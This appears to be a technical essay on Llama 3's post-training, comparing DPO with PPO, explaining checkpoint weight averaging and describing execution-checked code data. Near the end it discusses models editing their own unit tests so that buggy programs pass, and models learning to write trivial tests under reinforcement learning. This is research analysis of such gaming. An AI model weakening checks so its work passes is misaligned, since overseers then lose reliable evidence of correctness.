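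Generating responses for 512 prompts at a time instead of 64 cut a PPO run from 60 hours to 12, but some of the responses then came from a slightly outdated policy. The average score over 11 benchmarks fell from 61.7 to 61.1, close to DPO's 61.0 on the same data. In this case, most of PPO's advantage over DPO depended on sampling from the current policy, which makes PPO slow.

Meta would have saved less than these figures suggest. DPO is usually attractive partly because it needs no reward model, but Meta trained one in every round anyway. It also sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt for rejection sampling, whereas Ivison and colleagues normally sampled one per prompt for PPO. But rejection sampling finishes before training starts, so it can run on separate machines with software built for fast generation. PPO alternates between generating and training, so the generation software needs new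 weights after every update. Meta had already struggled with this on Llama 2, when generation slowed by a factor of about 20 until its engineers reorganised the weights.

Meta's claim about compute is therefore very plausible for the preference-training stage. Whether it holds for the whole loop depends on what PPO would have replaced. PPO would clearly have required more compute if Meta had used it in addition to rejection sampling, as it did for Llama 2, but the difference could have been much smaller if PPO had made rejection sampling unnecessary.

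### Is PPO less stable?

The best evidence that PPO is difficult to get right comes from a paper that recommends it, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024). Xu, Fu and colleagues trained Code Llama 34B on programming problems from the APPS benchmark, with a reward for passing the tests. Given five attempts per problem, the SFT model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems. A basic version of PPO reduced this to 18.0%.

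Basic PPO lowered the score, but three adjustments turned that drop into a gain. Rescaling the advantages (the differences between actual and predicted reward) within each batch brought the score back to 38.1%. Larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy raised it to 44.4%.

Ivison and colleagues also found that training with PPO for more than one epoch brought no improvement and occasionally made the model collapse entirely. Making several passes over each batch of responses destabilised training. An early version of their faster setup was also unstable because the value model learned too slowly to give the policy reliable predictions.

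DPO can also fail. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama 34B with DPO on correct and incorrect solutions from CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems. After one epoch, the model solved none of the problems and often produced meaningless code. Meta also had to stabilise DPO, which it says is why it made both of its changes to the loss, masking formatting tokens and adding a likelihood term.

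Meta's claim that PPO tends to be less stable is fair, because PPO has more parts that can go wrong. PPO might still have been stable at Meta, which had already used it to train a 70B model for Llama 2 and knew what a working setup looked like. But the 405B model was almost six times as large, and finding good settings takes repeated runs, which are expensive when each one is slow.

### Scaling a team

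A method can be "harder to scale" across people as well as machines. In Interconnects, Lambert quotes a team member on how a simple loop allowed people to work in parallel. The same team member also said that this loop had performed best in the team's tests and made results reproducible.

Reproducibility matters a lot in this arrangement. If two runs on the same data can differ by more than a point, the team can't tell whether a one-point rise came from the mathematics group's new data or from chance. PPO adds randomness because its training responses differ from run to run. With DPO, everyone can train on the same fixed pairs.

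Ivison and colleagues' results suggest that improving the preference data could matter more than the choice of algorithm. They trained Tülu 2 13B with DPO on 14 preference datasets, and the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Replacing DPO with PPO on the same data added 0.7 points on average. The datasets differed in size and some were poor, so a competent lab would not gain the full 9.5 points by switching datasets. But if a simple loop lets a team test and improve its data faster, it could easily make up for the 0.7 points lost by using DPO.

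Lambert reads the choice similarly. He thinks labs picked their algorithms mostly for simplicity, because their teams were still fairly new and were building modular systems. In his view, DPO scales more easily, but online reinforcement learning can ultimately perform better. He also co-wrote *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, so his opinion and that paper's results are not independent evidence.

### Experiments on the same data

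Meta's claim that DPO performed better is the one other experiments contradict most directly. Ivison and colleagues started both methods from the same SFT model and gave them the same preference pairs. DPO trained on the pairs directly, while PPO used a reward model trained on them to score the policy's responses to the same prompts. PPO had the higher average on all five datasets they compared, by 0.1 to 1.2 points.

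PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead on safety came almost entirely from one dataset, an early collection of votes from the public website Chatbot Arena. Training on that dataset with DPO had badly damaged the model's safety scores. On the other four datasets, PPO averaged slightly lower than DPO on safety.

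They also ran a smaller comparison on the April version of Llama 3 8B, starting from the base model and using their own SFT data:

| Training | Reasoning | Coding | Instruction following | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 58.6 | 56.4 | 42.6 | 61.3 |
| DPO | 56.2 | 55.6 | 50.4 | 64.1 |
| PPO, 8B reward model | 57.0 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 64.9 |
| PPO, 70B reward model | 60.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 | 65.8 |
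| PPO, 70B reward model, more maths and code prompts | 40.6 | 48.2 | 53.0 | 58.9 |

Their text describes DPO as the better method here, but PPO scored higher. The wording is probably a slip, since they also write that the trends match their other experiments, where PPO scored higher too. The last row suggests that training can be unstable. It uses the same reward model as the row above, but a prompt set with more mathematics and code reduced the reasoning score by 20 points. With Llama 2 13B, a similar change had lowered it by less than one point.

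Xu and colleagues found larger differences in favour of PPO. They also tested iterative DPO, with a reward model or a set of tests labelling the latest model's responses, which is closer to what Meta did than DPO on a fixed dataset. Their programming results were:

| Benchmark | Model | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory | Code Llama 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
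| APPS, introductory | Code Llama 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| APPS, introductory | Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests | Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

PPO performed better relative to SFT as the model grew. It was slightly worse than SFT at 7B and almost six points better at 34B. If that trend continued to 405B, PPO would be hard to scale because of the engineering, not because of its results. However, three model sizes from one family are too few to rely on.

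On ordinary dialogue the methods were much closer. GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses to plain DPO's in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and the rest were ties. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% and lost 28%. In a safety experiment with Llama 2 7B, 99.9% of iterative DPO's responses were safe, as were 99.5% of PPO's, but PPO's scored far higher for helpfulness. Xu and colleagues claim that PPO beat other methods "in all cases", but their data don't quite support this. SFT did best on the smallest Code Llama model, and iterative DPO made the original Llama 7B safer than PPO did.

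They explain PPO's advantage with a small example. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the reference model gives the first two a probability of 50% each and the third a probability of zero. The only preference pair ranks the first above the second. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the second response has zero probability, so a policy that writes the third response 90% of the time and the first 10% has the same loss as one that always writes the first. PPO can't arrive at that policy, because its penalty for departing from the reference model would be infinite. Real models never assign a probability of exactly zero, but a toy experiment with eight possible responses showed a milder version of the effect, in which DPO raised the probability of one response that the data didn't cover from 11% to 23%.

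### What happened on IFEval?

Meta singled out IFEval, and the results of Ivison and colleagues on this benchmark may agree with Meta's. They report instruction following as the average of three benchmarks, IFEval and two versions of AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to judge responses. Across the five datasets, PPO was only 0.1 points ahead of DPO on this average, although it led by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and tended to do better on the older AlpacaEval. PPO must therefore have been behind on IFEval by about three points or more. Ivison and colleagues don't draw this conclusion themselves, and it applies to the average over the Llama 2 13B models, not necessarily to each of them.

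A longer PPO run shows how such a gap could arise. Over three epochs, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, but the IFEval score peaked about halfway through the first epoch and then fell, and GSM8K accuracy peaked at the end of the first epoch. The reward model was trained on GPT-4's preferences, so more training against it raised the scores GPT-4 gave as a judge. It did not directly reward the policy for meeting word counts or following formatting rules.

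Something similar could have happened at Meta, though this is a guess, since Meta describes neither its PPO reward nor how it decided when to stop training. A reward model trained mostly on general conversation may give a high score to a pleasant answer of 350 words when the user asked for 400. PPO would keep pushing the policy towards such answers throughout training, whereas rejection sampling can only choose among responses the model already writes.

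### How both findings could be true

Ivison et al. and Xu et al. found that PPO generally performed better than DPO, while Meta found the opposite. The results may differ because the teams compared different things.

Meta's version of DPO was much stronger than the plain method, and a safety experiment by Xu and colleagues shows how much similar changes can help. DPO applied to a general SFT model gave safe responses only 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning first on safe responses from the preference dataset raised this to 71.8%. Dropping pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and also dropping pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. Meta took similar steps when it fine-tuned on selected responses and filtered for clear preferences. But helpfulness did not always rise with safety. Dropping the pairs with two unsafe responses raised DPO's helpfulness score to 2.46,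 above the 1.69 of PPO trained from the general SFT model, but also dropping the pairs with two safe responses lowered it to −2.86.

The comparisons also left out Meta's likelihood term. In Pang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a similar term had made a larger difference than almost all the gaps between DPO and PPO in these comparisons, so its absence may explain part of DPO's failure on code. The training pairs for APPS were also a problem. When the model couldn't solve a problem, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. This combination had lowered accuracy in the mathematics experiments of *3D-Properties*.

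PPO's advantage over DPO probably depends most on where the reward comes from. Its biggest wins came on programming problems, where tests supply a nearly perfect reward and the policy has little to exploit. With learned reward models, its average lead was less than a point. Improving the reward model didn't help much. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13B reward model with a 70B one, PPO's average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because of gains on GSM8K. More than four-fifths of Meta's comparisons were general English, for which no program can compute the reward.

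Meta had also used its reward model once before DPO began, for rejection sampling. Ivison and colleagues' data suggest that rejection sampling alone can capture much of a reward model's benefit. When their 70B reward model picked the best of 16 responses from the SFT model, accuracy on GSM8K was 67.0%, compared with 58.0% for a model trained by PPO against the same reward model. PPO did better on AlpacaEval 2, with 26.7% to 22.4%. The comparison favours rejection sampling, because the SFT model had 16 attempts at every test question, and a model trained on the selected responses won't fully match them. Still, PPO would have had less to add at Meta than in experiments that went straight from SFT to preference training.

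Finally, Ivison and colleagues gave both methods the same pairs but let PPO run about eight times as long, so the two had equal data but not equal compute. A lab with a deadline might instead compare one PPO run with several DPO runs on different data mixes, using the best of the DPO models or an average of them. DPO could do better in that comparison even if PPO gets more out of each pair. Meta doesn't say which comparison it made.

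### Meta's models after Llama 3.1

Meta's next major text model was Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024. Lambert's timeline in Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025) describes it as a much improved post-training of the smaller 3.1 models. The scores fit that description. According to SemiAnalysis, which took its figures from Meta's model card, Llama 3.3 scored 92.1 on IFEval and 77.0 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama 3.1 70B had scored 87.5 and 68.0, and even Llama 3.1 405B had scored 88.6 and 73.8. The 70B model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at 86.0 from 3.1 to 3.3.

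These gains show that the July 2024 recipe had left a good deal of room for improvement on IFEval, the benchmark Meta had cited in DPO's favour. They don't show whether DPO or PPO is better, because the model card's description, which NVIDIA's *llama 3 3 70b instruct* reproduces, lists SFT and "reinforcement learning with human feedback", a label that Meta could apply to either method.

Meta openly changed course with Llama 4 in April 2025. The launch post describes light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of what Meta disclosed, gives the same three stages. Meta explained that SFT and DPO "can over-constrain the model", presumably meaning that heavy imitation makes the policy's responses too similar, so online sampling produces little that is new.

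Online reinforcement learning includes PPO and many other algorithms, so Meta didn't necessarily go back to PPO itself. But it did go back to the family of methods that, less than nine months earlier, it had called less stable and harder to scale. Llama 4 is also a mixture of experts, so Meta gave up the dense architecture, its other choice in favour of simplicity.

The two changes may be connected. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters, about as many as the largest Llama 3 model, but uses only 17 billion of them for each token, so generating a token takes roughly one twenty-fourth of the arithmetic. The real saving would be smaller, because the weights still have to fit in memory and speed doesn't depend on arithmetic alone. But generation was the most computationally demanding part of PPO in Ivison and colleagues' experiments, and this design makes it much less demanding. Meta's 2024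 argument about compute therefore depended partly on its 405B model being dense, meaning that it uses every parameter for each token.

Meta released its next model, Muse Spark, more than a year after Llama 4. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Meta's new team still lags behind Anthropic and OpenAI in post-training. That opinion is about how the finished model behaves and doesn't show whether Meta still uses DPO.

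### Where DPO fits now

DPO was the only stage of the Llama 3 loop that trained the policy directly on comparisons between responses. More recent recipes combine it with online reinforcement learning, a change that the RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* dates to soon after Llama 3.1. The recipe for Tülu 3, from November 2024, goes from SFT to DPO and then to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are based on automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. For Llama 4, Meta ran DPO after the online stage.

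Before online training, DPO can improve the policy with little compute, so that the more compute-intensive online stage starts from better responses. After online training, it can correct tone, format or other qualities that people recognise but programs can't easily score. Meta's warning about over-constraining the model supports running DPO after online training, or at least keeping an early DPO stage short.

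Verifiable rewards also weaken Meta's argument from IFEval. A program can check whether a response has more than 400 words, so a lab can reward the policy for obeying such instructions without using a reward model. Xu and colleagues found PPO strongest in this setting, which also avoids the likely cause of PPO's decline on IFEval. The case for DPO is better in open-ended conversation, where the only evidence is that somebody preferred one response to another.

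In 2024, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he expected online DPO to eventually replace the manual rounds, once labs could automate the labelling. In online DPO, the current model generates new pairs during training. This would keep DPO's simple loss but bring back the compute needed for sampling.

DPO on fixed or periodically renewed preference pairs remains common in research. In 2026, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* and *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* used DPO, which doesn't require a value model or sampling after every update.

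## Averaging the weights of several checkpoints

For its text models, Meta averaged models at the reward model, SFT and DPO stages. These came from experiments with different versions of the data or different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* covers this in one sentence and doesn't give the number of models in each average, how Meta chose them or whether they counted equally.

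The simplest version counts every model equally:

θ_average = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ) / k

Here θ₁ is the list of the first model's weights, θ₂ is the second model's, and k is the number of models. If one weight is 0.10 in the first model, 0.13 in the second and 0.16 in the third, it is 0.13 in the average. Averaging requires no further training, and the averaged model is the same size as each original.

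### Two other kinds of averaging

An *ensemble* runs several models on the same text and averages their predictions for the next token, rather than their weights. It often performs better than its best member, but it has to run every model. At 2 bytes per weight, one copy of Llama 3 405B takes 810 GB, so an ensemble of five would take about 4 TB and five times the computation for every token. Averaging the five models' weights produces a single model that still takes 810 GB.

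Developers can also average checkpoints saved at different times in a single run. Meta did this at the end of pre-training, while it lowered the learning rate to zero. The paper gives the length of this phase as 40 million tokens. That figure may be a misprint, because Meta used batches of 16 million tokens late in pre-training, and 40 million tokens would allow only two or three updates.

Each training update depends on a small sample of the data, so the weights keep fluctuating even when the model has nearly stopped improving. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) explains that averaging checkpoints from a single run reduces this noise and might substitute for lowering the learning rate. In post-training, Meta averaged weights from separate runs, which can differ in what they learned as well as in their noise.

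### An example with two weights

It's not obvious that averaging separate runs should work, because a network's output is not a simple sum of its weights. Take a network with only two weights, which multiplies its input by the first and then by the second. Suppose the correct output for an input of 1 is 4. The table shows three pairs of trained models:

| Case | First model | Second model | Their outputs | Average of the outputs | Output of the averaged weights |
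|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in opposite directions | (2.1, 2.1) | (1.9, 1.9) | 4.41 and 3.61 | 4.01 | 4.00 |
| Errors in the same direction | (2.1, 2.1) | (2.2, 2.2) | 4.41 and 4.84 | 4.63 | 4.62 |
| Unrelated solutions | (2, 2) | (−2, −2) | 4 and 4 | 4 | 0 |

In the first case, the errors cancel and the average is better than either model. In the second, the average is better than one model and worse than the other. In the third, both models and their ensemble are perfect, but averaging the weights gives (0, 0), so the network always outputs zero. The loss is low at both ends of the line between those two models and high in the middle.

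A shared starting point makes the third case unlikely. If both runs start at (1.5, 1.5) and take small steps, they end up near (2, 2), because the loss rises on the way to the negative solution. Very large steps could carry one of them past that rise.

Averaging the weights of large networks seems to work better when the networks share part of their training. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes two earlier findings. Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from the same random weights, with the data in a different order. Averaging each pair gave a model no better than random guessing, but accuracy did not drop if the two runs shared the first part of their training. Neyshabur and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained checkpoint could be averaged without losing accuracy.

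Meta's runs probably met this condition. Within a round, the reward models and SFT models appear to start from the same pre-trained checkpoint, and the SFT learning rate was low. DPO runs that started from different SFT models would still have shared that checkpoint.

When models are close together, averaging their weights gives almost the same result as averaging their predictions. In the first row of the table, the models' outputs differ by 0.80, but the two kinds of average differ by only 0.01. Moving both models halfway towards (2, 2) would halve the first difference, to 0.40, and quarter the second, to 0.0025. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) derive this relationship for networks in general in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*. In one of their tests, consecutive checkpoints gave the same label to at most 87.33% of images, while the averaged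 model and the ensemble agreed on 95.26%.

For models further apart, Wortsman and colleagues derive an approximation:

loss of averaged weights − loss of ensemble ≈ ½ × α(1 − α) × (V − C)

α is the second model's share of the average. C is the curvature of the loss along the line between the models, and a bowl-shaped loss makes it positive, which favours averaging the weights. V measures how much the models disagree about answers that the averaged model considers plausible, which favours the ensemble. The approximation predicted the measured differences well, except for runs with a high learning rate.

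### The experiments Meta cites

Izmailov and colleagues averaged checkpoints from a single run, which is closer to what Meta did in pre-training than in post-training. They found that ordinary training tends to stop near the edge of a wide region of low loss. The best weights for new data differ slightly from the best weights for the training data, so a model near the edge can do noticeably worse on new data. Averaging moves the weights towards the middle of the region. One averaged image classifier had a slightly higher training loss than the ordinary one, but its test error was about 1.5 percentage points lower.

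On ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, ten extra epochs with averaging raised the accuracy of three existing networks by 0.6 to 0.8 points. The original networks did not get those extra epochs, so the comparison favours averaging. With equal training on the smaller CIFAR-100 benchmark, averaging still added 0.6 to 1.4 points. Another CIFAR-100 experiment kept the learning rate high throughout. The individual checkpoints were about 65% accurate, but their average reached 81.7%.

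*Model soups* is closer to Meta's post-training method. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and their captions, 72 times on ImageNet with random settings. They then compared averaging the weights of all 72 models with averaging only a selection, which they called a "greedy soup". To choose the models, they ranked them by accuracy on held-out data, started with the best and went down the list, keeping each one only if adding it didn't lower the averaged model's accuracy. This left five models.

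| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on five altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Average of all 72 models | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90% | 49.44% |

The greedy soup was 0.65 points better than the best single model on ImageNet and 2.9 points better on altered versions of ImageNet, which include sketches and unusual photographs. Averaging all the models gave lower accuracy than the best single model on ImageNet, but the highest accuracy on the altered versions. A lab that tests its averaged models only on data resembling the training set could therefore miss much of the benefit.

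The gain was smaller for a model that was already very accurate. The greedy method kept 14 of 58 runs of a large vision model and reached 90.94% accuracy, compared with 90.72% for the run with the best held-out score.

To find which models are worth averaging, Wortsman and colleagues also measured the angle between the directions in which each pair of runs had moved from the pre-trained checkpoint. Pairs with larger angles tended to gain more from averaging, and changing the learning rate, data augmentation or random seed could produce larger angles. This fits the two-weight example, where averaging helps only if the models make different errors. In most of their searches over a single hyperparameter, averaging the models from the two ends of the range beat every individual model in it. This would appeal to a lab with expensive training runs, since two runs could replace a longer search.

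Averaging worked much less well on language. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and T5, two older language models, 32 times on each of four text-classification tasks. Greedy soups improved the base-size models' scores by 0 to 1.4 points. Averaging all the runs lowered BERT-base's score from 59.1 to 0.0 on a test of grammatical judgement, and BERT-large's from 88.8 to 15.8 on recognising paraphrases. The learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, so the weights from some runs had probably moved too far from the others. These tasks also involve choosing a label, and averaging might have a different effect on writing long responses.

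Unlike ensembles, soups did not bring the models' confidence closer to their accuracy. This matters little for rejection sampling, which uses only the order of the scores.

### How Meta averaged its vision models

Meta describes averaging in more detail for the version of Llama 3 that processes images. It first trained models on several random subsets of the data, with different learning rates and values of weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. It then ranked the models by performance and averaged the weights of the best K, choosing K by evaluating the averaged models.

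Suppose four runs score 70, 69, 68 and 60. Meta would compare the best run with the averages of the top two, the top three and all four. If these four candidates score 70, 71, 71.5 and 69, K is 3. Unlike a greedy soup, this method can't skip a model that lowers the score and still include one ranked below it.

Meta reports that the averaged models "consistently" beat the best single model from the search and were less sensitive to the choice of hyperparameters. Part of this advantage may come from how K was chosen. If K = 1 was an option, the chosen model could never score below the best single run on the evaluation used to choose K. Meta doesn't say how large the gain was or whether it checked the result on separate data.

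Meta doesn't report how an averaged text model compares with the best single model in the average. The vision result is encouraging, but in that stage of training Meta updated only the image encoder and the adapter that connects it to the language model. The language model's weights, which do change in text post-training, stayed the same in every vision run, so averaging couldn't damage them.

### Merging models trained on different data

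Meta's "various versions of data" could range from small changes in filtering to mixes with very different amounts of code. Wortsman and colleagues tested a fairly extreme case by averaging the original CLIP with versions fine-tuned on six different image datasets. On CIFAR-100, which none of the versions had trained on, the average was 6.4 points more accurate than the original. The result depended heavily on which models they averaged.

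Merging models makes it easier to try different proportions than mixing the data before training. Two groups can each train a model once, then average the weights in any proportion, such as 30% of one and 70% of the other, without another run. But the merged model generally differs from one trained on both datasets together.

Suppose that dataset A has a loss of (w − 1)² for a single weight w, and dataset B has a loss of 4(w − 3)². Separate training gives w = 1 for A and w = 3 for B, and their average is 2. Training on an equal mix gives 2.6, because B is more sensitive to changes in w:

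| Method | w | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average of the two models | 2.0 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Training on an equal mix | 2.6 | 2.56 | 0.64 |

If B contained safety examples, the equal average would lose much more safety than the mix. An average with 20% of A and 80% of B would also reach 2.6, but in a real model no single proportion would suit every weight. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) considers the same choice for models that are meant to be helpful, honest and harmless.

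Other work uses merging to repair safety lost in fine-tuning, which can make a safe model less safe even if the new data are harmless. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) proposes fine-tuning a safe model on the new task, then merging the result with the model from before fine-tuning. Across several models and tasks, this improved task performance while preserving much of the original safety.

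The merging method can matter too. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which proposes merging only selected layers, compares three methods on Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned for school mathematics or medical questions. Linear averaging did about as well as DARE, which randomly drops some of the changes made by fine-tuning and enlarges the rest. TIES, which drops small changes and resolves conflicts over whether a weight should rise or fall, was less reliable. It improved the safety of Llama 2 fine-tuned for mathematics, but in the other tests it lost some of the benefit of fine-tuning and sometimes made the model more harmful.

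These experiments merge a safe model with one fine-tuned for a narrow task. Meta's runs were probably more alike, especially if every data mix included safety examples, so averaging them should have been less risky. But if Meta ranked its text models only by helpfulness or capability, a run that had become less willing to refuse dangerous requests could still rank highly and make the averaged model somewhat less willing to refuse them too.

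## Data for code and mathematics

Meta built training data for particular skills. It could automate much of this work for code and mathematics because a computer can run a program or check a final answer without an annotator.

### The code expert

Meta used the code expert to help collect annotations and to write candidate responses for rejection sampling on coding prompts. To make the expert, Meta branched off the main pre-training run and trained on 1 trillion more tokens, more than 85% of them code. Meta doesn't give the expert's size, but if it had 405 billion parameters, the branch would have added about 6% to the compute for the main run, which used 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta used a similar method for *Code Llama* (2023), training Llama 2 on 500 billion more tokens.

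In the last several thousand training steps, Meta trained the expert on code from whole repositories and extended its context window to 16,000 tokens. Meta then post-trained the expert much like the chat model, but with SFT and DPO data mainly about code.

Meta doesn't mention merging the code expert's weights into Llama 3. The chat model therefore seems to have learned from the expert's extra trillion training tokens only indirectly, by training on text the expert generated.

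### Why the 405B model gained nothing from its own code

In Meta's early coding experiments, the 8B and 70B models improved when trained on data generated by a larger model. Meta had no larger model to generate data for the 405B model, and training it on its own data did not help or even made it worse. Meta gives no figures for either result.

Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMathInstruct-2*, measured the benefit of a larger teacher in mathematics. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. The model reached 30.1% on held-out problems when trained on its own solutions and 37.9% when trained on solutions written by Llama 3.1 405B Instruct. Both datasets had the same questions and the same number of solutions per question, all with the correct final answer. However, the larger teacher had also been post-trained, so size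 may not explain the whole difference.

A short calculation shows why a model's own samples may teach it nothing. SFT moves the weights in the direction that makes each training response more likely, written ∇ log π(y). If the policy π wrote the responses itself, the average direction is:

Σ π(y) × ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

When a model trains on its own unfiltered responses, the updates cancel on average, leaving only noise from the finite sample. This happens because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so raising some must lower others. Meta appears to have restarted SFT from the pre-trained checkpoint, but that wouldn't help much, because even perfect imitation would only reproduce the model that generated the data, including its mistakes.

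Filtering the programs with tests prevents the cancellation. Suppose a model solves each problem in 60% of its attempts, and a test accepts 95% of the correct programs and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 programs, the test accepts 57 correct and 8 wrong, so 88% of the accepted programs are correct. A model that imitated them perfectly would do much better than the model that wrote them.

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, found this pattern in a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Training the model on its own unfiltered solutions lowered its score on two editions of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. They then had the model check each solution for consistency with the question, factual errors and correctness, and kept only those that passed every check. Training on these solutions raised the combined coding score 8.3 points above the original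 model's. The model ran no code and saw no reference solutions during the checks, so a model's own judgement can be a useful filter.

Filtering isn't always necessary, though. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tuned it on those solutions without checking whether they worked. All six models they tried improved. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 12.7% to 16.2% on one edition of LiveCodeBench, but only to 13.5% on a larger one. Qwen3-30B rose from 42.4% to 55.3% on the smaller edition.

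These results are consistent with the calculation, because Zhang and colleagues changed the sampling temperature and cut off unlikely tokens, so the samples no longer followed the model's own distribution. They suggest that training on these altered samples helps because some positions in a program allow only one correct token, while others allow several good choices. The training removes unlikely errors where only one token is correct and keeps variety where several are good. Changing the temperature without training had little effect, with Qwen3-30B scoring between 41.3% and 43.5%.

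Lee and Liang also cut off unlikely tokens, and their unfiltered data did harm, so whether such data helps probably depends on the sampling settings and the model. Meta doesn't report the settings for its failed experiment. Zhang and colleagues tested nothing larger than 30 billion parameters, so Meta's result may still hold at 405 billion, but it doesn't show that unverified code is useless for every model.

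### One problem through Meta's checks

Meta found that Llama 3 had trouble following coding instructions and fixing bugs, and that it made syntax errors and wrote incorrect programs. Meta addressed these problems by running the code the model wrote. The following example is invented, but Meta used each step in it.

First, Meta picks a random piece of existing code, for example a few lines that sort meetings by start time. Llama 3 then writes a new problem inspired by it, such as finding the largest number of meetings in progress at once. In this problem, a meeting that ends at ten doesn't overlap with one that starts at ten. Starting from real code produces a wider range of problems than asking a model to invent them from nothing.

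Llama 3 then writes a solution in a given language, such as Python. Meta found it helpful to include general rules of good programming in the prompt and to ask the model to explain its reasoning in comments.

The program then goes through a parser, which catches syntax errors, and a linter, which looks for likely mistakes without running it. In this case, the linter finds that the program uses a function it never imports. Llama 3 receives the problem, its faulty solution and the error message, and adds the missing import.

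The model now writes unit tests, which are short programs that call the function and compare the result with an expected value. One test uses two meetings, the first from nine to ten and the second from ten to eleven, and the expected value is 1. The function returns 2 because it counts the second meeting before removing the first. Meta sends the model the test output and asks for a revision. The model changes the order of the two operations, and the tests pass. The dialogue can then go into the SFT data, which includes only dialogues that pass every check.

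Meta produced about 1 million dialogues this way. The model got about 20% of solutions wrong at first and then corrected them. If that share applies to the final million, discarding failed first attempts would have lost about 200,000 dialogues, probably including many of the harder ones. Meta takes the corrections as a sign that the model "learned from the execution feedback", but the weights don't change during a revision, so any lasting improvement comes from the later fine-tuning.

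The method extends one Meta used for *Code Llama*, where Meta ran the code instead of collecting human feedback because annotation required professional developers. For each problem, Code Llama 7B wrote tests and then ten solutions, and Meta kept the first solution that passed. This produced about 14,000 examples, compared with the million for Llama 3, and the model was not given a chance to fix solutions that failed.

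*UnitCoder* (2025) describes an independent pipeline that also starts from existing code, generates tests and has a model revise functions that fail. The pipeline produced more than 500,000 programs, and training on them improved benchmark scores. This result supports the general approach but doesn't show how much the approach contributed to Llama 3's coding ability.

### When the model changes its own tests

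After a failed test, Llama 3 could change either the program or the test. In the meeting example, it could keep the bug and change the expected answer from 1 to 2. The program would then pass, and a wrong solution would enter the training data.

Model-written tests are often wrong, so Meta had good reason to allow such changes. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had the April Llama 3 70B Instruct model write ten tests for each HumanEval problem. It predicted 84.7% of the expected outputs correctly, but only 49.4% of its test suites were free of errors, compared with 59.2% for GPT-4o.

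They then let the 70B model revise its programs but not its tests. After two revisions based on its own tests, the share of correct programs fell from 79.9% to 73.8%. With correct tests, it rose to 84.8%. On these problems, when a program failed one of the model's own tests, the test was wrong more often than the program. If Llama 3 had never been allowed to change its tests, it would therefore have spoiled many correct programs.

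The errors also cluster by problem. If each expected output independently had an 84.7% chance of being correct, only 19% of suites with ten tests would be free of errors, far below the 49.4% that Chen and colleagues found. The model seems to get most tests right on some problems and many wrong on others, perhaps because it bases those tests on a wrong interpretation of the problem. The program may be based on the same interpretation, in which case it will pass the incorrect tests without any revision.

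*Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) finds that the tests most likely to expose a bug tend to be difficult edge cases, for which the model is less likely to predict the correct output. When such a test fails, either the program or the test could be wrong, and the model has to determine which on the kind of case where it is least reliable.

Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) write in *Code-A1* that a single model rewarded for both its code and its tests can learn to write trivial tests if it sees the code when writing them. They instead train a second model to find bugs in the first model's programs. They also run every test on a known correct solution and replace any wrong expected output.

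Meta's model received no direct reward for passing tests, so it had less opportunity to learn to weaken them. But it wrote the tests for its own solutions, so dialogues with weakened tests could pass the filter and train the next round's model to do the same. Meta says it doesn't guarantee that the programs are fully correct. It doesn't report how often the model changed the tests instead of the program, or how many of the accepted programs would pass independent tests.

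Despite these faults, model-written tests can be good enough for training. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that rewards from generated tests gave improvements competitive with those from correct tests. However, the model that wrote the generated tests had been trained to write them.

### Translation and backtranslation

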